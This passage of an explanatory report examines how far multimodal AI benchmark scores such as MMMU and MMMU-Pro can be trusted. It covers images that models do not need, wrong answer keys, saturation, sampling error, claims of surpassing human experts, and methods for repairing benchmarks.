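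| Finding the same pattern | 80% | 14.7% | 8.8% | 5.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, according to Chen and colleagues, but missed half of these puzzles. It could usually follow a line across intersections, a task on which Claude scored zero, and both Gemini and GPT-5.2 did fairly well on logical patterns. Chen and colleagues suggest that models do better when a puzzle follows a rule they can put into words.

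The comparison with children is much weaker than the comparison with adults. Chen and colleagues claim that leading models consistently fail tasks that even three-year-olds find effortless, and most of the models they tested scored below the average three-year-old. But Gemini scored above that average and about 20 points below typical six-year-olds. The children, 20 in each age group from a single school population, took only 20 of the questions, so Gemini's gap with the six-year-olds amounts to about four questions.

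*TopoPerception*, the benchmark of abstract line patterns, had reported even worse results in November 2025. Zhou and colleagues tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 300 of the easiest images. None scored above 33.3%, the highest expected score without using the images.

Zhou and colleagues also report that models with stronger reasoning tended to score lower, and suggest that reasoning may interfere with perception. The scores are weak evidence for this because two of the five options are never right. A model that perceives nothing can therefore score anywhere from 0% to about 33%, depending on how often it picks those two. A fall from 30% to 12% may only mean that the model picked them more often.

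#### Scores later in 2026

Models have since closed much of the gap with adults on *BabyVision*. The model card for *Kimi K3*, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives a score of 85.7% when the model can write and run Python programs. That is about eight points below the adults' score and far above January's top model score of 49.7%.

The model used Python to get this score, so the score is weak evidence of how well it reads a picture without running programs. A program can search a maze for a route or compare two patterns pixel by pixel, so a model may solve such puzzles without becoming better at seeing them. The answer would still depend on the image, because the program works on the image, and that may be all that matters to someone who lets the model run programs.

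On ZeroBench, the set of deliberately difficult puzzles, Kimi K3 scored 23% without Python and 41% with it. These figures count a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, so a single attempt would score lower. In June 2026, the newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported a new high of 57.2% for Seed 2.1 Turbo, up from 33.0% for the previous leader on the same leaderboard. The Kimi K3 and Seed scores may not be comparable, since they come from different sources and the newsletter doesn't give the number of attempts or the tools used.

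Progress has been similar on BLINK, a set of classic vision problems that need no special knowledge. People score 95.7% on it, according to Chen and colleagues, and The Aggregate Digest reported a score of 81.4% for the best model in the same month.

Models still have room to improve on newer tests. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for Humanity's Sixth Sense, which tests intuitive visual reasoning about images and videos, Gemini 4 Argon is first with 55.4%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 53.6%. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* tested models on 161 tasks about scientific images and let them run code and use tools to inspect the images. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%.

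*VIALS-AA* also shows that a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on another. Each model attempted every task three times, and Gemini 4 Carbon was right all three times on 103 of the 161 tasks. Models that solved similar numbers of tasks at least once differed greatly in how consistently they solved them. Examining the images more did not necessarily help either, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same (60% and 59%).

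By late 2026, leading models no longer generally fail at simple visual puzzles. But a high MMMU score still doesn't show which of these puzzles a model can solve, since Gemini 3 Pro had a high score when it could count stacked blocks only a fifth of the time.

### Why written reasoning does not settle the matter

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a detailed description of the picture in that reasoning does not prove that the model used the picture. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, tangled lines connect three pieces of rubbish (a cup, a newspaper and an apple core) to three coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro described the cup's line as starting at its dot, curving down the left side along the outermost path, running along the bottom and going up to the green bin. The line actually leads to the blue bin, although the description reads as if the model had traced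 it.

In this case the wrong answer exposes the error. If the question had been multiple-choice, the model could have given the same kind of description and still guessed the right answer, as the text-only chest X-ray model that Asadi and colleagues trained often did.

A language model can produce a plausible description of an image by using what the image encoder passes on, or by inferring from the question what such a picture usually shows. When the picture is typical, both methods produce much the same text. The description is better evidence that the model used the image if it includes details that the question doesn't suggest, and better still if those details change correctly when the tester changes the picture.

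Some benchmarks use a second model to grade the reasoning. Huang and colleagues mention that MathVerse uses GPT-4 for this, to catch right answers that a model reached by luck. They chose linked questions instead, partly because such judges are biased and inconsistent. This kind of grading also checks only whether the steps are correct and lead to the answer, and can't show whether the model actually used them to reach it.

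From the models' written reasoning, Chen and colleagues argue that models fail because they turn continuous shapes into words, which lose the exact curve or contour, whereas people compare the shapes directly. This explanation fits the results, but the text can't show what happened before the model wrote it. A model might instead lose the contour in its image encoder and then describe what little remained.

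#### Evidence from inside the model

Using a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, avoids some of these problems because the activations exist whatever the model writes. In June 2026, Ben-Levi and colleagues published classifiers that use activations to detect mirage-like replies, meaning replies that match what the model writes when it isn't given the image.

To stop the classifiers from relying on the topic of the question, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write four paraphrases of each question and looked for cases where one version produced a mirage-like reply and another did not. Both versions in such a pair use the same image and ask nearly the same question, so a classifier that tells them apart must be using something other than the topic.

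The results were strongest on radiology questions and much weaker on MMMU-Pro, the benchmark closest to MMMU. On MMMU-Pro, the classifier was right 65% of the time for one model and 58% for the other, compared with 58% and 55% for a classifier that used only the words of the replies. That advantage of three to seven points is too small to be much help in judging an MMMU score.

A different classifier, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, did far better and was right 96% to 97% of the time on the radiology questions. But this high accuracy may come from how Ben-Levi and colleagues assigned the labels, which was by comparing the model's replies with and without the image. A reply counted as non-mirage-like if the model, when it had no image, wrote that it couldn't answer or was uncertain. The activations without the image may contain that refusal, so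 the classifier could recover the label without detecting anything about how the model uses images.

Ben-Levi and colleagues found the signal in the language model but not in the image encoder or the connector. This is expected if an encoder processes an image the same way whatever the question, and it suggests that tests of the encoder alone can't show whether a model used the image for a particular answer.

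To show that the activations reflect the cause of an answer, researchers would have to change them and see whether the answer changes. Ben-Levi and colleagues name several such interventions as future work. Until then, changing the image is a more direct test, and it works on models whose activations outsiders can't inspect.

### From failed linked questions to "no comprehension"

Huang and colleagues conclude that a model can choose the right answer without actual comprehension. It is tempting to go further and conclude that the models don't understand images at all. The full argument runs as follows:

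1. Anyone who solves an item by understanding it is able to answer the linked perception and knowledge questions.
2. Anyone who is able to answer a question answers it correctly when asked.
3. The model solved the item but got a linked question wrong.
4. Therefore the model did not solve the item by understanding it.
5. This happens so often that the model does not understand images.

The third step is a plain observation, and the fourth follows if the first two are true. Both are doubtful.

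The first premise depends on how well the question writers chose the linked questions. In one MMEvalPro triple, GPT-4o correctly worked out angle BOC from the rule that it equals 90° plus half of angle BAC. The perception question asked how many triangles the figure contains, and GPT-4o miscounted because it included AOC, which is not a triangle in the figure. The miscount is an error of perception, but finding the angle doesn't require counting the triangles, so the miscount doesn't show that GPT-4o found the angle without understanding the figure.

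The same triple casts doubt on the second premise. GPT-4o had just used the rule about the two angles to solve the original item, but it failed to choose that rule when the knowledge question listed it as an option. The graduate students made similar errors. When they solved an MMMU item, they still got its knowledge question wrong 19% of the time and its perception question wrong 6% of the time. They surely understood some of the items on which they made these errors, although a few of their right answers were no doubt guesses.

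The fifth step goes from particular items to the model as a whole, and the results contradict its conclusion. Adding the images raised GPT-4o's score on the triples from 8% to 30%, which should not have happened if the model could not use images. The increase fits a model that uses images unreliably much better than one that cannot use them at all. A model that answers each question correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get all three right on only 51% of the triples, so joint credit would make it look far less capable than it is.

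*BabyVision* also raises the possibility that a model might see more than it can put into words. Young children can often trace a path before they can describe it, so Chen and colleagues asked three image generators to draw the solutions to 280 of the puzzles. The best, NanoBanana-Pro, solved 18.3%, and none of the three solved a single maze. The generators are different systems from the models that answered in words, so this result doesn't rule out hidden ability in those models, but it doesn't support the idea that having to answer in words was the main obstacle.

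The reply that people also make mistakes has limits. The students' rate of getting all three questions in a triple right was about 86% of their score on the original items, compared with about 46% for GPT-4o. More importantly, unreliable perception doesn't easily explain why GPT-4o's success on the original items was unrelated to its success on the perception questions. A model that relied on the image for both answers should tend to get both right when the image is easy to read and both wrong when it is hard to read.

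The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o could often read the images but could also choose the right option without reading them closely. Poorly matched perception questions, such as the one about triangles, could also weaken the link, but students' answers to the same MMMU triples show a clear link. A hospital that wants a model to read scans should therefore ask for its results on changed images or linked questions about scans, since even a model that reads scans fairly well may have got its exam score without relying on that ability.

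## Checking for wrong labels, exhausted questions and small differences

A score also depends on the accuracy of the answer key, on how many questions still separate strong models from weaker ones, and on luck. All three matter more as scores rise. A few errors in the answer key hardly affect the result when a model misses 45% of the questions, but the best models now miss only about 10% of MMMU-Pro.

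### Scores in late 2026

The figures for the newest models come from outside evaluators. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* listed GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88%. Vals AI, which also tests other developers' models, ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first on September 1 with 90.64%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 89.88%. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

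Scores from different evaluators can differ by more than a generation of models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), a model card from May, gives MMMU-Pro scores for several models that Vals AI also tested:

| Model | Google DeepMind | Vals AI | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.6% | 88.3% | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.2% | 88.3% | 7.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 88.2% | 7.7 |
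| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 83.6% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.2% | 85.6% | 10.4 |

Vals AI uses a version with four options per question, whereas the benchmark's standard form has up to ten. If Google DeepMind's figures are for ten options, guessing explains part of the gap. Claude Opus 4.7's 75.2% becomes 71.6% after correcting for chance. A model that knew that share of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score 78.7%, which accounts for 3.5 of the 10.4 points. The other 6.9 points may come from wrong options being easier to eliminate and from differences in prompts and settings. The ranking also depends on the evaluator, since Gemini 3.5 Flash leads GPT-5.5 by 2.4 points in one column and ties with it in the other.

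Some scores on such lists clearly don't measure ability. Vals AI lists Qwen 3.5 Plus at 22.77%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and Qwen 3.5 Flash, a cheaper model from the same family, at 81.91%. The low score is much more likely to come from a failed run or many unusable replies than from an inability to answer the questions.

Recent scores on the original MMMU mostly come from the models' developers. AI Stats, a website that collects them, lists 84.2% for GPT-5 and 86% for Qwen 3.6 Plus, which came out in April 2026. Chen and colleagues gave a figure of 92.8% for Gemini 3 Pro.

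### Benchmarks that developers have stopped reporting

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model launched in September 2026, does not include MMMU, MMMU-Pro or MathVista in its results tables. The multimodal section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers four other tests, including GDP.pdf, which tests comprehension of professional documents, and OSWorld 2.0, in which the model operates a computer.

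Google's May model card had already dropped MathVista but still included MMMU-Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), from July, and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), from August, leave out MMMU-Pro but keep CharXiv Reasoning, a test on complex charts. The multimodal results Google DeepMind published for Gemini 4 are for two newer benchmarks, Chartography and Blueprint-Bench 2.

The companies don't explain these omissions. Saturation is a plausible reason. The top twelve models on Vals AI's MMMU-Pro list are within 2.7 points of each other, while the five models in Google's Gemini 4 table range from 46.2% to 72.5% on Chartography. But companies also like to publish results on tests where their models come first, so an omission doesn't prove that a benchmark has stopped being useful.

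### Questions that no longer separate models

Yuan and colleagues measured saturation item by item. They tested 12 models from five companies, ranging from lightweight to flagship, on all 23,250 items in 18 benchmarks, including MMMU, MMMU-Pro and MathVista. On 49.7% of the items, the models' average accuracy was above 90%.

Saturated questions, which every model answers correctly, shrink the differences between models' overall scores. Suppose every model solves half of a benchmark, and on the other half one model gets 60% and another 70%. Their overall scores are 80% and 85%, so a ten-point difference on the harder half becomes a five-point difference overall. A reader who sees only the overall scores might also conclude that both models have nearly mastered the subject, though they fail 40% and 30% of the harder half.

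Saturation varies so much between benchmarks that a single figure for "multimodal benchmarks" would hide the differences. Yuan and colleagues first set aside the items that models could often answer from the text alone. Of the remaining items, 74.1% were saturated in CountBench, a counting benchmark, compared with 1.0% in the science benchmark MME-SCI and none in ZeroBench.

### Defective questions

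All 12 models got the same 695 of the 23,250 items wrong. When people checked these items, 27.8% (about 193) turned out to be defective, though the rest may be the hardest questions in the collection. Yuan and colleagues call the defective items pseudo-hard and describe three kinds of defect.

Some questions have a wrong stored answer. If a picture shows four apples and the answer key lists three, every model that counts correctly loses the mark. Other questions are ambiguous, because more than one answer is defensible or the image doesn't show enough to decide, for instance when a leaf hides what might be a fifth apple. There are also marking faults, where the program rejects a correct reply of 1/2 because the stored answer is 0.5.

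Checking only the questions that every model fails misses most of the defects. In the same study, a wider search using model judges and then human reviewers confirmed 1,569 defective items, about eight times as many as the narrower check. That is 6.7% of the whole collection, and the true share is probably higher, because the search excluded saturated items and those that models could often answer from the text.

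#### Finding suspicious answers in old results

Every benchmark run produces a file of replies to individual questions, which auditors can search for signs of bad labels. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, searched three small models' replies to the 1,500 questions in MMStar. On 134 questions (8.9%), all the models that gave a readable answer chose the same option, which differed from the one in the answer key.

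The 8.9% can't be read as the answer key's error rate, because models often make the same mistakes. When two of these three models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% if their mistakes were unrelated. The suspicious questions were most common in fine-grained perception (14.4%), where small models might all miss the same detail. Degtiarev and colleagues therefore call the 134 questions candidates and leave human reviewers to decide whether the labels are wrong.

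Audits can also have faults. An early version of the team's software sometimes filled in a model's answer from the answer key. Fixing this multiplied the number of unanimous conflicts by eleven.

These searches also can't find a wrong label that the models agree with. If the models give the same wrong answer as the answer key, the item looks like an easy one that they all got right.

#### Estimating how many labels are wrong

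Estimating how often a benchmark's answer key is wrong requires checking items chosen without regard to how models did on them. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a benchmark about long documents, acknowledges that its corrections were not chosen this way. They come from questions that one system answered confidently but was marked wrong on, which is an efficient way to find errors but does not measure the overall error rate. In about 95 other cases, a capable system disagreed with the answer key, but the reviewers left the key unchanged because they could not prove it wrong.

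Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, rechecked 5,700 questions from all 57 subjects of MMLU, a text-only exam benchmark. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors, but found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed. A benchmark can therefore have an acceptable average error rate and still include a subject whose scores are close to meaningless.

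*SAFIRE* (2026), a benchmark of questions about fire and smoke, reports errors in 12.9% of the 2,800 annotations that people checked. After correction, models scored 1.3 to 5.4 points higher on these questions than on the full benchmark, and their ranking stayed broadly the same. The two sets of questions differ, so the corrections may not explain the whole gap.

The highest rate comes from *DatBench*, whose filters discarded 42% of the driving questions in MME-RealWorld (a separate benchmark from MME). Some questions had wrong labels, and others had images too poor for a person to recognise the object in question.

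The evidence about MMMU itself is indirect. In 2023, experts examined 150 of GPT-4V's errors and attributed three of them (2%) to wrong stored answers. GPT-4V missed about 44% of the questions, which suggests that roughly 0.02 × 0.44 = 0.9% of all items have wrong stored answers. With only three cases, the true figure could easily be 2.5%. It could be even higher, because the experts did not examine items where GPT-4V's answer matched a wrong stored answer.

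Even 0.9% matters more as models improve. It made up 2% of GPT-4V's errors, but it would make up about 6% of the errors of a model that scores 86%. The DatBench and MMGist audits both included MathVista, but the overall rates above don't include a separate figure for it. Some MME subtasks are so small that a single bad label can noticeably change their scores.

### How wrong labels limit a score

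If a share e of the stored answers is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores

maximum honest score = 1 − e

If 6% of the stored answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 94%. Ambiguous questions lower the highest achievable score less predictably, because a good model will sometimes pick the reading the question writer intended.

A score above this limit is suspicious. Suppose reviewers establish that 60 of a benchmark's 1,000 stored answers are wrong, and a model scores 96%. Even if the model got the other 940 questions right, it must have matched at least 20 of the wrong answers. It may have memorised them from leaked copies of the benchmark.

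A model can also match these labels without having seen the key. The reviewers may have been mistaken about some of the 60, or the model may have made the same error as the question writer, particularly where a wrong answer is tempting. Clerical slips are more informative, such as a key that lists B when the worked solution clearly leads to C. No line of reasoning leads to B, so a model that repeatedly matches such slips has probably seen the key.

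A tester can apply this check to a model with any score by looking only at the items with wrong labels. A model that scores 85% overall but matches 40 of the 60 wrong labels deserves more suspicion than one that scores 93% and matches two.

By the same reasoning, a model's score puts an upper limit on the share of wrong labels. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 90.64% on Vals AI's version of MMMU-Pro, so at most 9.4% of the labels can be wrong, unless some of the model's answers matched wrong labels.

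### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that its designers could have asked, and another selection of the same difficulty would give a slightly different score. If the items are like a random sample from a large supply of similar questions, the standard error of a score p on n items is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

About 95% of the time, the score a model would get on the whole supply lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score it got on the sample:

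| Benchmark portion | Items | Score | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU validation | 900 | 85% | ±2.3 |
| MathVista testmini | 1,000 | 90% | ±1.9 |
| MMMU-Pro, Vals AI's version | about 1,700 | 90.64% | ±1.4 |
| One MMMU subject, validation | 30 | 85% | about ±13 |

The last row matters to anyone choosing a model for one field. A model that scores 85% on MMMU's 30 validation questions in a medical subject could plausibly have a true accuracy of 75% or 95% on such questions.

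Published margins of error are not always 95% intervals. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports an MMMU-Pro score of 89.31% ±0.74 for that model. The formula gives a standard error of 0.75 points for 1,700 items, so the printed margin appears to be one standard error. A margin of that size covers the true value only about two thirds of the time, and the 95% interval is about ±1.5 points.

MME is particularly sensitive to single answers because its small subtasks count as much as its large ones. In a subtask with 30 images and 60 questions, one wrong answer lowers accuracy by 1.67 percentage points and accuracy+ by 3.33, so the subtask score falls by 5 points out of 200. The loss is 7.5 points on the code subtask and 0.75 on the landmark subtask. A few answers on the smallest subtasks can therefore outweigh a real improvement on the largest.

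The formula assumes that items are independent. When several questions come from the same textbook or concern the same figure, the true interval is wider. The formula also leaves out the effects of prompt format, which Rosenthal and colleagues found could change even recent models' scores by several points.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose that model A scores 86% on MMMU's 900 validation items and model B scores 84%. If each had taken a different set of 900 questions, the 95% interval for the difference would be 2.0 ± 3.3 points, and nobody could tell which was better. But both models answered the same questions, so a tester can compare them item by item:

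| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 735 | 39 |
| **A wrong** | 21 | 105 |

The 735 items that both models solved and the 105 that both missed contain no information about which is better. Only the 60 items on which they differ count. Let b be the number that only A got right and c the number that only B got right. Then, for small differences,

difference = (b − c) ÷ n

standard error ≈ √(b + c) ÷ n

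Here the difference is 18 ÷ 900 = 2.0 points and the standard error is √60 ÷ 900 = 0.86 points. The interval is 2.0 ± 1.7, which excludes zero, so A is probably better on questions like these.

The comparison is more precise because the random choice of questions affects both models alike. If the sample happens to contain many easy questions, both scores rise and the difference hardly changes. The gain in precision depends on how often the models get the same questions right or wrong. If A and B kept their overall scores but differed on 160 questions, the interval would be 2.0 ± 2.8, and the lead could be due to chance.

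As a rough rule, the lead, counted in items, should be more than twice the square root of the number of items on which the models differ. A's lead of 18 is large enough if the models differ on 60 items, where the threshold is about 15.5, but not if they differ on 160, where it is about 25.

This test requires the replies to individual questions, but most leaderboards publish only totals. As Degtiarev and colleagues point out, the software already saves those replies, so publishing them would take little effort. Without them, readers have to use the wider, unpaired interval. On Vals AI's MMMU-Pro list, first and second place are 0.76 points apart, or about 13 questions out of 1,700. The unpaired interval for the difference between two such models is about ±2 points, so the order of the top six is uncertain. The leader of a list of 93 models has probably also benefited from some luck.

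DatologyAI's *DatBench* argues that gains of a few percent more plausibly reflect overfitting to a benchmark's quirks than better models. That is too sweeping as a general rule, because comparing two models on the same questions can show that a two-point gain isn't due to chance. But such a comparison can't show why one model does better, only that it does better on questions with those quirks.

### Claims that models have passed human experts

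Vals AI concludes from its MMMU-Pro results that leading models have slightly surpassed the upper end of human expert performance. It compares Claude Fable 5.1's score of 90.64% with a human expert range of 76.2% to 88.6%.

The human range comes from a different test, the original MMMU, which the 90 final-year students took with access to textbooks. For MMMU-Pro, Yue and colleagues only estimated human scores, and their range of 73.0% to 85.4% is for questions with ten options, whereas Vals AI used four. A model score of 90.64% is above both ranges, but no person took the version of the test that Vals AI used.

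The upper end of the human range, 88.6%, is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it may well reflect luck rather than outstanding ability. No student took the whole exam, so the figure has to combine different people's results. Suppose that it combines the best of the three students' scores in each subject, and that 76.2% combines the worst. If every student had an 82.4% chance of answering each question correctly, the midpoint of the range, individual scores on the 30 questions each student answered would vary with a standard deviation of about seven points. The best of three such students would average 88.3% and the worst 76.5%, so luck alone could produce almost all of the published range. This calculation is simplified, since students in the same subject find some of the same questions hard.

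The model's lead over that figure is 2.0 ± 2.5 points, which is within sampling error. Its lead over the midpoint is about eight points, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Leading models probably now do better on such exam questions than a typical final-year student with a textbook. No experienced professionals took part, so the comparison doesn't show whether models outperform them.

MathVista's human score of 60.3% is much easier to beat. It comes from online workers who answered under a time limit, so it depends on their speed and motivation as well as their mathematical ability. A model that scores 70% has done better than those workers under those conditions, but that does not show that it is better than people in general at visual mathematics.

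Wrong labels lower human scores too, because a person who answers correctly is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. A model that has learned the key's mistakes or the question writers' habits can outscore people who know the subject better. A fair comparison requires corrected labels, the same questions and options for people and models, and human participants with the expertise named in the claim being tested.

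## Repairing a benchmark and what the repairs achieve

A benchmark's designers can remove the questions that models answer without the image, rewrite them, or replace the whole set with new or secret questions. Scores usually fall after such a repair, but that alone is weak evidence that it worked. Scores would also fall if the remaining questions were ambiguous, or if the designers had kept the ones the tested models get wrong. It is better evidence if the image gain rises more than it does when the designers remove the same number of questions at random.

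Four of the best-documented repairs consist mainly of removing items:

| Repaired set | Main reason for removing an item | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | Most of four text-only models usually answer it | 1,730 |
| MMGist | Text-only models often answer it, nearly all models solve it, or it is defective | 7,262 of 23,250 |
| B-Clean version of MMMU-Pro | At least one of the compared models answers it without the image | 428 of 1,730 |
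| VSI-Bench-Debiased | Its answer is easy to predict from the other questions | 2,362 of 5,130 |

### MMMU-Pro's text-only filter

To build MMMU-Pro in 2024, Yue and colleagues gave the MMMU questions, without images, to four open language models, including Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B. Each model had to answer every question ten times, even if it indicated that it needed the image. The team dropped a question if at least three of the four models each answered it correctly more than five times. They then sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions, 60 per subject. While extending the option lists, human experts removed another 70 that had no clear connection to their images.

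This rule hardly ever removes a question because of lucky guesses. A model that guesses among four options has about a 2% chance of being right more than five times in ten, and three of four such models would do so on about three questions in 100,000. But the rule is lenient, because it keeps a question that two models answer correctly every time and the other two answer correctly five times in ten, although the average text-only accuracy on that question is 75%.

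The filter is less effective against newer models. In tests by Asadi and colleagues, three of them answered 45% to 50% of MMMU-Pro without the images. The filter could remove only questions that its four models could answer without the images in 2024. A question about an obscure treaty would pass if those models had no information about the treaty, but a later model that did might answer it without the image. The longer option lists probably made the questions easier to answer without images, because the lists contain patterns of their own and the team added them after running the filter. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that subtle statistical shortcuts may remain. Rerunning the filter with each generation of models would help, but the benchmark would shrink every time, and old scores would no longer be comparable with new ones.

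### Questions inside a screenshot

MMMU-Pro also has a second version of each question, which the model receives only as a picture. To make it, annotators displayed the question and its options on a simulated screen, with varied backgrounds and fonts, and took a screenshot or photograph. The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of the scores on the two versions, so a score from the ordinary version alone is a different measure.

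Yue and colleagues also asked models to copy out the text in the screenshots, and measured how closely the copy matched the original:

| Model | Ordinary version | Screenshot version | Match of copied text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.0% | 49.7% | 92.3% |
| InternVL2-Llama3-76B | 41.9% | 38.0% | 88.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 38.0% | 24.0% | 87.8% |
| Random choice | 12.8% | 12.4% | |

LLaVA-OneVision copied the text about as well as InternVL2 but lost 14 points, while InternVL2 lost four. Misread letters therefore can't explain most of LLaVA-OneVision's loss. These figures fit Yue and colleagues' view that models struggle to combine the text with the rest of the picture.

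Putting the question in a screenshot makes the image necessary, but only because removing the image also removes the question. A model that reads well can still extract the question and use the same shortcuts as before. A no-image score near chance would therefore not show whether the diagram matters. A more informative test would cover the diagram and leave the question visible.

### MMGist's three filters

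Yuan and colleagues combined the items of 18 benchmarks and filtered them in three steps:

| Problem | Rule for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image not needed | Five models average above 50% without the image (80% for yes/no items) | 9,465 | 13,785 |
| Saturation | Twelve models average above 90% with the image | 4,954 | 8,831 |
| Defects | At least three of five judge models, and then human experts, find a fault | 1,569 | 7,262 |

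In the last step, simple rules flagged 5,477 suspicious items, such as those that every model got wrong or where the most common answer differed from the stored one. The judge models then reviewed these items twice, the second time with access to one another's verdicts.

The process kept 31.2% of all items, including 96.0% of ZeroBench but only 15.7% of MMMU. Some MMMU items were removed because strong and weak models alike now solve them with the image, which makes them useless for comparing models but not faulty. The remaining items can still allow shortcuts, since a four-option item can stay even if text-only models answer it correctly half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. Yuan and colleagues note that the selection depends on their panel of models and will need repeating as models improve.

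The average score of the 27 tested models fell by 20.3 points, from about 62% to 42%. Yuan and colleagues report that MMGist separates models 78% better, but they measure separation as the standard deviation of the scores divided by the mean, which rises when the mean falls even if the standard deviation stays the same. The published scores imply that the standard deviation rose from 9.6 to 11.5 points, or about 20%. The saving in GPU time is clearer, since running a 27-billion-parameter model through all 18 benchmarks took 775 GPU hours and MMGist has 69% fewer items.

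Searching for defects can also remove good questions. The *DatBench* team had GPT-5.2 review items that all of their small models had missed, and discarded 24.3% of MMMU-Pro as mislabelled, ambiguous or illegible. Many of the discarded items were probably just hard, since Claude Fable 5.1 has matched more than 90% of the stored answers in a four-option version. The team chose to be strict because it had more items than it needed.

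### B-Clean and scores below chance

B-Clean, the method that Asadi and colleagues propose, has the strictest rule. Each model in a comparison first answers the whole benchmark without images. The tester then deletes every item that any model got right and runs all the models on the remaining items with images. The tester can also train a text-only model on the deleted items and remove any remaining items it can answer, but the published results don't include this step.

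B-Clean removed 75.3% of MMMU-Pro when it compared GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro. Lucky guesses account for much of this. Three models guessing independently would remove 1 − 0.75³ = 57.8% of a four-option benchmark, however good its questions were. They would remove about 34% of MMMU-Pro, which has longer lists of options and where random choice scores 12.8%. Asadi and colleagues caution that a high removal rate does not necessarily mean a benchmark is poor.

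Scores fell in all but one case:

| Benchmark (items left) | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (428) | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (514) | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (240) | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

After B-Clean, GPT-5.1 scored below 20% on MicroVQA, which is worse than random guessing among its five options. The way B-Clean selects items can cause this. Suppose a model ignores the images in 100 five-option items, gets no help from the text, and always picks the same option for a given question. It gets about 20 right. B-Clean deletes those 20, and the model repeats its wrong choices on the other 80 and scores 0%. If it guessed afresh each time, it would score about 20%. A model that does use images is also affected, because when an image leaves it unsure and it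 falls back on the text, it picks an option already known to be wrong.

So 15.4% doesn't show that GPT-5.1 reads microscope images worse than a random guesser would. (On only 240 items, sampling error could also explain a gap of this size.)

B-Clean also removes items that did test vision. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 MicroVQA items correctly with the images and 456 without them. B-Clean kept only 37 of the 641 and removed the other 604. Even if those 604 include all 456 items that GPT-5.1 could answer without the image, it got at least 148 of them right only with the image. B-Clean removed these because one of the Gemini models had answered them without the image.

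Asadi and colleagues say that the resulting scores are relative and should not be compared with the score of a model that took no part in the cleaning. Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that cleaning the text also misses one kind of mirage, in which a model answers from a false internal picture, but they have not tested this.

### Comparing a repair with random removal

Brown and colleagues compared each of their repairs with removing the same number of items at random. Random removal leaves the image gain unchanged on average, but any one selection may raise or lower it. The spread of these changes shows how much chance alone can alter the gain, and a repair has to produce a larger change than that.

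VSI-Bench-Debiased leaves out 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench. Filters written for each type of question removed those with predictable answers, such as the size of an object that is close to the average for its kind. A LLaVA-Video-7B model trained on similar questions was then tested. The model's answers were not used to choose which questions to remove, so this test avoids B-Clean's selection problem.

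| Questions | With video | Without video | Gain from the video (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,130 | 57.1% | 44.7% | 12.4 |
| After targeted removal | 48.7% | 32.0% | 16.7 |
| After random removal, ten trials | | | 12.4 on average (standard deviation 0.6) |

The targeted removal clearly had an effect that random removal did not, and the change in the mix of questions does not explain it. The targeted removal took out 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. When Brown and colleagues removed the same number of questions from each type at random, the gain from the video stayed at 12.4 points. With an automated method that used the same quotas, the gain reached 14.5 to 14.7 points.

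Among the seven models tested, the gain grew most for the two with the highest scores without the video. For the other five, it changed by between −0.5 and +2.2 points. The repair therefore seems to matter mainly for models that have learned the benchmark's patterns. It is also incomplete, since training on similar questions still raised LLaVA-Video's score without the video by 11.7 points on the repaired set, compared with 18.8 on the original.

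On MMMU, targeted removal did no better than random removal. Brown and colleagues used their Test-set Stress-Test to pick 100 of the 900 validation items for removal, and the image gain of LLaVA-OneVision-7B rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points. In 1,000 random removals of the same size, the gain ranged from 4.6 to 8.8 points. One would expect this if models answer MMMU questions mostly from general knowledge, because removing items with predictable answers doesn't remove that knowledge. But Brown and colleagues call the comparison weak, because the same model's gain hardly changed on VSI-Bench either.

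They also conclude that there is no single correct set of questions to remove. Two versions of their diagnostic, a language model and a simpler statistical program, chose sets that shared only 68 questions out of 1,132.

Removing predictable answers can create a new pattern. *DatBench* discards an open-ended question if any one of 27 models answers it without the image. One question in VQA v2 asks for the colour of a toilet, and models correctly reply "white". If such a filter removes all the white toilets, models can safely assume that any remaining toilet is not white. The repaired test also no longer resembles users' photographs, in which most toilets are white.

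### Does it matter if the ranking stays the same?

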